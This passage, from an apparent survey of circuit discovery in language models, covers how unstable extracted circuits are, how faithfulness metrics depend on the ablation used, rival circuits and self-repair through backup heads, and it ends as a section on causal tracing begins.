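| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 22% |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% | 0.51 | 18% |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 6% |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |
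| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% | 0.77 | 74% |

The averages obscure important differences between the results. The perfect overlap on verb agreement in GPT-2 small seems to come from circuits with a single connection. In four of the bootstrap rows, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% to 80% of the prompts. Those circuits show that the method is unstable, but they are too unfaithful to the model to count as rival explanations. The results for GPT-2 small on indirect objects and for both Llama models on years are better evidence of rival explanations, since those circuits had much lower errors and still differed. Bootstrapping is supposed to imitate drawing a new sample, yet it gave much less overlap than new datasets did, so the original datasets probably differed from the generated ones in size or content.

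Changing the settings moved the answer further. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG returned a circuit of 28 connections with an error of 19%. Méloux and colleagues then used the median score across prompts instead of the sum, and patched in activations from a second prompt instead of average activations. The new circuit had 10 connections and an error of 20%. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Their errors are so close that they give almost no reason to prefer either circuit.

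Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap and the variation in circuit error under bootstrap resampling. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes a simple version of this check, which repeats the circuit search on three resampled datasets and reports the average overlap. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core if the connections around it vary between resamples. They also tested only the EAP family.

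Part of the instability can be fixed. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out a flaw in how EAP-IG computes its scores. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, even if the activation changes only where the gradient is small. Suppose the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path between two prompts and 0 over the second half, while the activation stays at 0 until the midpoint and then rises to 1. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × 1 = 1. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient by the change in each segment and add the results, which gives 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. They tested this on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, using subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. The circuits overlapped at least about as much as with EAP-IG, and often more, with comparable faithfulness.

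High overlap across repeated runs does not show that a circuit is right. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two attribution methods on six tasks in five models. Circuits from the two methods for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. Much of the overlap came from general-purpose components, mostly MLP layers. An engineer should therefore compare overlap within a task with both chance and overlap between tasks.

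Stability also depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani found the most important 10% of parts for each prompt and checked what share of them were also important on at least half of the task's other prompts. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP layers but only 3.9% for individual neurons. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemma-3-12B, where the same components recurred across splits of the data while the top connections varied. Sometimes the variation has little practical effect. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), the connections found in Gemma-2-2B had overlaps of 0.58 to 0.77 across resamples, but the vectors computed from them to steer the model were nearly the same.

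### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

The same circuit can score differently under different tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices behind every ablation test, including whether to ablate components or connections, what value to replace them with, and whether to ablate at every token position. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

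Miller and colleagues tried several combinations of ablation choices on Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification, which had originally scored 87%. Ablating connections instead of components gave substantially higher scores. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when every token position was ablated than when only those outside the circuit's specified positions were. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis gave a median score well above 100%, which means that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

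The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the gaps first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and worried that a circuit with a good average might fail on many cases. Wu and colleagues later showed that most of these extreme scores come from dividing by a tiny gap. On the prompts with the worst scores, the absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be small.

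The choice of ablation also partly determines which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs rather than trained. One program computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. In the compiled model, one connection carries only the position of each character. Replacing its activation with one from another input leaves the positions unchanged, so the model still works and the circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the circuit must include it. Three circuit-finding algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on such models because the reference circuit assumed zero ablation, while the algorithms used resampling or an approximation of it. Miller and colleagues switched to a reference circuit that assumed resampling. They also adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections instead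 of components, as the third, ACDC, already did. All three then recovered the reference circuit perfectly. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit, so two circuits can be ranked or called equally good only under the same test.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether structurally different circuits also compute different things. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, so they could count how often each word had occurred in training. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model was supposed to continue by copying the target. This copying rule was the same in all five conditions. In four of them, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, and the bands were matched for word length.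 The fifth, a control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency.

They ran ACDC three times per condition, each time with newly sampled words, on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and all 75 did better than 100 random circuits of the same size. Removing only the circuit from a model reduced its accuracy to 0.44% or less. This rules out a completely separate backup circuit that works under this ablation, because such a circuit would have preserved the copying.

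Comparing the circuits' structure alone would have suggested that the models process rare and common words differently. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also larger. The share of connections that appeared in every circuit fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest.

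The researchers then tested what the differing connections did. They took the connections common to all five conditions, which form the universal core, and added those found in only one condition. If the additions were specialized, they should mainly have improved accuracy on that condition.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Universal core's accuracy, as share of full circuit's | Gain on own condition (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) |
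|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The gains were almost as large on the other conditions, while adding the same number of random connections gained only one to three points. The supposedly specialized connections were also unstable, and only about 1% appeared in all three runs. They were not essential either, because a larger core of all connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in the models above 70 million parameters.

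In a further test that did not depend on the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. They call the pattern phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialized but show no reliable sign of computing different things. Their explanation is that many connections are individually dispensable, as in the two-part example, so small differences in the prompts determine which ones a greedy search keeps.

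They also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides the problem. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that contributes at least one connection to the circuit. This coarse evaluation lets information through connections that the algorithm rejected. The universal core was 12% to 62% accurate when the researchers kept only its own connections, and 51% to 99% accurate under the coarse evaluation. The coarse evaluation inflated accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

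This negative result is convincing only if the tests could have detected specialization. As a positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule the model copied from the prompt, and under the other it answered from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall from the table relied on MLP layers. The average overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also transferred almost perfectly, while the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect a difference in mechanism, at least when it is this clear.

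Some of the evidence that circuits are interchangeable is weaker than it looks. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. But their average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The agreement rates therefore don't show that the circuits fail on the same prompts, though they do show that circuits from the same word-frequency band agreed no more often than circuits from different bands. Transfer between bands was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, while circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of what the others use. They may be right, but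 an engineer who used common words to locate the copying circuit would still miss part of the circuit for rare ones.

The researchers note that they varied only word frequency, in one family of fairly small models. When they repeated the main structural and transfer tests on subject–verb agreement, circuits again differed but transferred well, although the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. ACDC keeps or removes each connection at all token positions at once, so the study could not detect specialization by position, nor could it detect specialization among features inside a component. The smallest advantage the study could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The results are evidence that extraction is noisy and that several subgraphs are adequate, but they do not settle whether the model contains several independent pathways.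 Researchers would have to ablate several circuits together to find out.

### Versions of a task that need different circuits

The copying experiment shows that low overlap does not prove that two mechanisms differ. This affects how to interpret another result from Wu and colleagues, who found circuits for individual prompts and grouped them by sentence template. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of templates is unlimited. Most of their evidence is structural, but the strongest is a case in which they patched a circuit found on one prompt to encourage a plural verb on another, and the patch encouraged the singular instead.

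Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran the missing transfer tests in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence or switching it from active to passive voice, and ran the tests on GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the variation expected from resampling the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither.

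Some failures were large. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that they partly coincide. The seven pairs that failed both ways are clearer evidence of different mechanisms. Overlap predicted the outcome poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

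A wider mix of prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues combined equal numbers of box questions and addition problems and found a single circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the combined circuit's connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. An engineer who pools varied prompts may therefore get a circuit that works on all of them, but can't tell from its faithfulness score whether it is one mechanism or two joined together.

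## Searching for rival explanations of the same behaviour

Repeating a localization finds a rival explanation only by chance, so a researcher who wants to know whether rivals exist has to search for them deliberately. In a network with a handful of neurons, the researcher can check every candidate. In a pretrained language model, a complete check is feasible only within a small group of neurons. For whole circuits, the practical option is to repeat the search while penalising the connections it has already chosen. As models grow, these searches cover a smaller share of the possible explanations, and it becomes harder to tell whether the model uses a rival or the search constructed it.

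### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks to compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their main example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. A full explanation of the network identifies which simpler logical steps it combines (for example "A or B" together with "not both") and which neurons carry out each step.

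Researchers can look for a circuit and its interpretation in either order. In the "where-then-what" strategy, they find the circuit first. Méloux and colleagues tested every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. If a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are, it can be interpreted as an OR gate with a threshold of 0.5 or an AND gate with a threshold of 1.5. An interpretation of a circuit counted as valid if every gate's output followed correctly from the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

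In the "what-then-where" strategy, researchers write down an algorithm, then look for neurons that could carry out its steps. To test a mapping from steps to neurons, they replace the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input, make the same substitution in the algorithm, and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. A mapping is perfect if the outputs match for every pair of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect mappings for both.

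| What might have been unique | Strategy | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Where-then-what | 85 circuits without errors |
| The interpretation of one circuit | Where-then-what | 535.8 on average |
| The algorithm | What-then-where | both algorithms tested fit perfectly |
| The location of one algorithm | What-then-where | 159 mappings for the two algorithms together |

Some of these explanations are nearly the same. The 85 circuits include every subnetwork that works, so two of them may differ only by a harmless connection. In another network of the same size, the formulas "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))" fit the same pair of neurons with the 0s and 1s swapped. Many people would consider these a single explanation. Restricting the interpretations to logic gates also increases their number. The neuron in the example above counts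 its inputs, and both the OR and the AND are partial descriptions of that. But some of the ambiguity is real. In the same network, either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could serve as the step "A or B" with a perfect score. Someone who wanted to change that step would have no reason to prefer one neuron to the other.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first counts are lower limits because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations,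 although the decline stopped being statistically significant after four functions. This reduction is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks, but these networks had only six hidden neurons.

The researchers also found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate. An explanation can therefore pass these tests without describing anything the network learned in training.

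They also trained a larger network on a more realistic task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones. Its first two hidden layers had 128 neurons each, and the following layers had three each. They could enumerate circuits only in the last, narrow part, where they found 3,209 that worked. Any valid circuit in the first part could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This shows that the problem remains with realistic inputs, but the part they enumerated was as small as before. Bayat Makou and colleagues take their copying circuits, found in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, as evidence that the problem persists in such models. However, they sampled those circuits, and nobody can list all the alternatives in a model of that size.

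### Every subset of twelve neurons

An exhaustive search for rival explanations is possible in a language model if the question is narrow enough. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal and 0.91 after the removal of 18 random neurons from the same layers.

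The comparison with random neurons shows that the group matters, but not whether the change required all 18 neurons or whether different neurons would also have produced it. Yavuz investigated both questions in smaller models, with groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. Yavuz chose the six neurons with the strongest measured effects and the next six by a gradient estimate, and intervened on them only at the last token of the prompt. Yavuz then measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. The answer flips when the margin falls below zero.

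The first study tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing the 12 neurons reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of single neurons added up almost exactly and carried over to rephrased questions. Zeroing a group chosen on the first ten questions also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new ones. In eight of the ten questions, two subsets with no neurons in common each produced at least half of the full effect.

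There was no sign that the neurons carried information about Paris or any other city, although results like these would usually be good evidence that they hold the answer. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically deviating by 0.12 from an average of about 2.5 in size. The neurons supplied a roughly constant signal that later parts of the model depended on, so the disjoint subsets were different ways to remove that signal. A search for rival explanations has the same faults as the test it uses, and zero ablation is especially likely to find parts that supply a constant signal.

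The second study resembled the Goodfire demonstration more closely. Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba, and the second gives Scar. Three models from different developers knew nearly all the separate facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly. For each question that a model could answer with a sufficient margin, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the combined question. Yavuz counted a flip if the model then preferred the first-step answer, Simba, to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never caused a flip.

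| Model | Chains tested | Chains flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest flipping subset, median (range) | Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

A few neurons were usually enough to flip the answer, and in 17 of the 28 flipped chains, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it. On the Lion King question, the smallest flipping subset had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. Yavuz checked the text Qwen produced with four different four-neuron subsets. All of them led to "Simba", but they all contained the same two neurons. The disjoint subsets in the table flipped the margin, but Yavuz did not check what text the models would produce with them.

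Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains whose original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz marks this finding as exploratory, since the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results and the chains also differed in other ways. Still, additive effects would produce this pattern, and the effects were close to additive in all three models. Suppose the neurons' effects add up to 6 logits. If the margin is 2.5, two halves worth 3 logits each can each flip the answer. If the margin is 4, two disjoint subsets would need more than 8 logits between them, so at most one can flip it. Whether a group looks unique may therefore depend largely on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

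The neurons may not simply supply the name "Simba". Patching in activations from the combined question of a different chain, which has nothing to do with Simba, also reduced the margin by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect evidently came from disrupting the correct answer. The selected neurons were still somewhat specific to their own question, because they had little effect on other chains even when Yavuz used the matching first-step activations for those chains.

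These results are direct evidence that several interventions can produce the same change, which is a weaker claim than saying the model contains several mechanisms. If a dozen neurons each push the output a little, many combinations of them will push it far enough to produce the change, even if all twelve normally work together as one mechanism. The study also covers only the 12 chosen neurons, so it can show that a rival explanation exists among them but can't rule out rivals elsewhere.

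### Penalising overlap with earlier circuits

GPT-2 small has too many connections for anyone to test every circuit. Chen and colleagues instead changed what the search rewards. They started from DiscoGP, a method for finding standalone circuits, which gives each connection e an adjustable number l_e. A function σ converts this number into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the connection stays in the circuit. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers for all the connections together to minimise

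loss = fidelity + λ_s · sparsity + λ_c · completeness + λ_o · overlap(R)

The fidelity term is high when the circuit gives wrong answers, and the sparsity term is high when it keeps many connections. The completeness term is high when the rest of the model can still do the task without the circuit. Each λ sets the weight of its term. Chen and colleagues added the last term:

overlap(R) = (1/|E|) · (sum of σ(l_e) over every connection e in R)

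Here R is the set of connections selected earlier, and |E| is the number of connections in the whole model. The sparsity term is the same sum over all the connections, so reusing an old connection adds a larger penalty than using a new one. In the two-part example y = min(1, a + b), if the first search found a, the penalty would push the second search towards b.

On indirect object identification, the method returned two circuits that both chose the right name on every prompt:

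| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy on its own | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 connections in either, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight further sets of prompts, seven on grammar and one on Python documentation, pairs of circuits had accuracies between 91% and 100% and overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%.

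Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to what chance would produce. For circuits A and B, the calculation is easy to do. If they were random selections from GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, the expected number of shared connections would be

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46

and the expected overlap would be 46/2,401, or 1.9%. The observed 96 is about twice as many, and with a standard deviation of about 6.5 this is far more than random selection would explain. So the two circuits have something in common, even though the search was trying to keep them apart. It is also true that more than 90% of each circuit is missing from the other.

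The two circuits overlap much more in their components than in their connections. They contain 68% and 73% of the model's components, and these sets overlap by 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes. The circuits mostly route information differently between the same heads and MLP layers. Removing a whole head would probably damage both, so the low overlap in connections doesn't mean that the model has two physically separate mechanisms.

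The penalty made a difference. Without it, two runs with different random seeds had an overlap of 18.5% on the same task. Chen and colleagues point out that someone who tried only a few seeds could mistake this overlap for stability. They also varied the order in which ACDC tests the attention heads within a layer, although that order plays no role in the model. The resulting circuits averaged 353 connections, but only 174 were in all of them. Testing order therefore affects the result in a real language model too, as it did in the two-part example.

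### Twenty circuits and a core of three connections

Chen and colleagues next repeated each search 20 times. With random seeds alone, the 20 circuits for indirect objects averaged 987 connections. Of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all 20 circuits. With the penalty, the circuits averaged 929 connections, and 11 of 7,382 appeared in all of them. Average accuracy stayed above 99.5% in both cases. The pattern was similar in Pythia-160M, although average accuracy was only about 80%.

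The paper interprets the small intersections as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. This seems too strong. An intersection can only shrink as circuits are added, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common. Finding 11 in every circuit, despite a penalty for reusing them, is evidence that those connections are special. The number of shared connections also stayed at 11 from the sixteenth circuit to the twentieth. An appendix to the paper calls such connections "highly robust or essentially indispensable".

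The 11 connections alone solve the task with over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues searched among them and found a circuit of three connections that chooses the right name on 86.7% of prompts with everything else set to zero. The three connections form a single chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to an attention head in the eleventh of the twelve layers (head 10.7, counting from zero), and then to the output.

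They then removed these connections from the otherwise intact model:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the three connections is indispensable, which is correct for each one by itself, but the model fails when any two are missing. Guessing between the two names would be right half of the time, so at 31% accuracy the damaged model picks the wrong one more often than the right one. A researcher who tested only single connections would have missed this failure.

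The numbers are also odd for a chain. If the model relied on the chain, removing one link should do as much damage as removing three, because the chain breaks when any link is missing. Removing one link does almost no damage, which suggests that the intact model does not need the chain. Removing a second link must then do damage in some other way, perhaps because the MLP layer and the head also feed other parts of the model. Chen and colleagues do not explain this pattern.

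Their evidence that the model can do without all three connections is even weaker. When they banned all three from the search, it no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It succeeded only after they divided the prompts by the order of the names. In one kind of prompt, the answer is always the first name mentioned ("Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to"), and in the other it is always the second. A circuit for only one kind can therefore score 100% by copying the name in a fixed position, without working out which name occurs twice. Rai and colleagues give some reason to take the division seriously, since they found pairs of versions of this task where the circuit for each version failed on the other, in all three models they tested. But a circuit that solves only one kind of prompt is solving an easier task, so it is not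 a rival explanation of how the model does the whole task.

### Whether the model uses the rival circuits

A circuit can produce the right answer by itself without describing how the full model produces it. Choosing which of 32,491 connections to keep is a kind of training, and it can select a circuit that the full model does not normally use.

The three-connection circuit may be an example. Where an attention head reads depends on a comparison of information from different positions. This circuit cuts off that information, so head 10.7 reads all positions equally. Wang and colleagues describe the head as a "negative name mover", which lowers the scores of the names it reads. The subject's name occurs twice in the prompt and the indirect object's name once, so the head should lower the subject's score more, leaving the indirect object's name with the higher score. In the full model, the head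 mostly reads the indirect object's name and so lowers the score of the right answer. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the circuit succeeds because the head behaves differently than it does in the full model.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a similar problem with patching. Critics of one method warned that an intervention can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism at work. Its defenders replied that the method still predicts and controls the model's behaviour. That may be enough for changing the output, but not for learning what the model does without intervention.

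Fewer such routes can pass a stricter test. Accuracy on this task compares only two names and doesn't measure the rest of the model's output. Chen and colleagues used another method, Edge Pruning, with two losses. One rewarded the right answer, and the other rewarded matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

| Task | Loss | Lowest overlap between runs | Average connections | Accuracy |
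|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Right answer | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Indirect object | Full distribution | 0.340 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python documentation | Right answer | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | Full distribution | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

Overlap rose at least threefold. The larger circuits explain little of this increase, because two random circuits of 499 connections would still overlap by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues think the stability is misleading, since the stricter loss keeps connections that preserve the general output but are irrelevant to the task. They are probably right about some of those connections. But the result also shows that many of the rivals differ from the full model, and from one another, in ways that the two-name test cannot detect. Even under the stricter loss, an overlap of 0.34 means that the search does not settle on a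 single circuit.

### Why rivals should exist

Chen and colleagues also use subset sums to argue mathematically that many circuits should have the same effect. If four connections contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4, the subsets {1, 4} and {2, 3} share no member but both add up to 5. With thousands of connections, there are far more subsets than distinguishable totals, so many subsets must have nearly the same total.

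To apply this to a model, they assume that each connection makes a fixed contribution to the outputs on each test prompt. They list the contributions of connection e across all prompts and outputs as a vector s_e with D entries. With N prompts and m outputs per prompt, D = N × m. The effect of a circuit C is then approximately

S(C) = sum of s_e over every connection e in C

Now divide the space of possible totals into a grid with cells of width δ. If no entry of any s_e is larger than B, the totals for circuits of k connections fall into at most

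K = (⌈2kB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

cells, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the number of possible circuits of that size is greater than K, at least two of them must be in the same cell, and their effects differ by at most δ for every output. If there are enough circuits per cell, some pair in a cell must also have a low overlap. The last step concerns the answers. If the full model prefers its top answer by a margin γ, and a circuit changes no logit by as much as γ/2, the top answer stays the same.

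The counting is sound, but it shows only that two circuits have similar effects on the output. Both could differ from the full model in similar ways, so the argument must also assume that they match it. It further assumes that the model is approximately linear, which is reasonable for small changes but doubtful for circuits that remove 97% of the connections.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the test compares more outputs. The proof's simplified graph has one connection for each head and each MLP layer, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 connections and at most 2^156 circuits. Since K is at least 2^D, the argument can work only if D, the number of outputs compared, is less than 156. With two logits per prompt, the test must use fewer than 78 prompts. The more detailed graph has about 2^6,400 circuits of 1,000 connections, but a test on every token in GPT-2's vocabulary compares about 50,000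 outputs for a single prompt, which is too many for the argument to work. Rivals could still exist, but the argument no longer shows that they must. This is consistent with the Edge Pruning results, where matching the full distribution made the circuits more alike.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

A different kind of rival, such as the backup heads for indirect object identification, appears when researchers damage the model. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produced these heads, since it favours networks that learn substitutes.

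In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for. For each layer, they measured its direct effect, meaning what its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token without passing through later layers. Then they ablated one layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured all the direct effects again. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed.

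*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by subtracting the drop in output after a head is ablated from the head's direct effect. In its example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. If ablating the head lowers the output by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues found a second kind of compensation. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the preferred token, but they lower it less when the attention layer that supports this token is missing. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

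Chen and colleagues argue that their rival circuits are all present and active while the model runs normally, unlike backups, which become important only after damage. Their experiments do not establish this. A standalone circuit runs with everything else set to zero, so a circuit that leaves out the usual name mover heads runs under the kind of damage that triggers backups. Some of the rival circuits might therefore work only because parts of them compensate for what the search has removed.

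The idea that backups are inactive until something breaks may itself be too simple. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, the researchers changed it gradually and measured how much other units contributed to the correct verdict. They found that a unit's contribution roughly followed a straight line:

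contribution = own + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is deleted and −1 when it is reversed. The constant "own" is what the unit contributes at λ = 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If own = 1 and γ = −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 without the signal and 4 with it reversed. A researcher who only deletes the signal sees an unhelpful unit become helpful. The line shows that the unit was already responding to the signal by reducing support for the verdict, and that the deletion removed this response.

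Of 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of them the slope was negative. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. The other three did not, and the main study covered only one task, so some backups may still work like a switch. The rule also held only between the normal signal and its full reversal.

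When someone deletes the components a search has found, backup components can preserve the behaviour, but a second circuit that barely overlaps with the first may not. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads, the model still scored the right name higher by nearly the same margin as before. When Chen and colleagues removed circuit A, about 93% of circuit B's connections were still in place, but circuit B did not take over, and the model chose the right name only 46% of the time. This is partly because the completeness term favours circuits whose removal breaks the task. Circuit B's existence is therefore a good reason not to call circuit A *the* mechanism, but it is not evidence that the behaviour would survive the removal of A.

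## Editing and steering at the located place

The choice between rival locations matters most when an engineer wants to change what the model does. If several parts of the model pass the same tests, editing the one a method happened to return may work no better than editing another. Researchers have studied this most closely for single facts, because the best-known method for locating a fact came with a method for rewriting it there.

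### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching in the denoising direction. One of their examples is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, should complete with "Seattle". The method needs three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt and saves all its activations.
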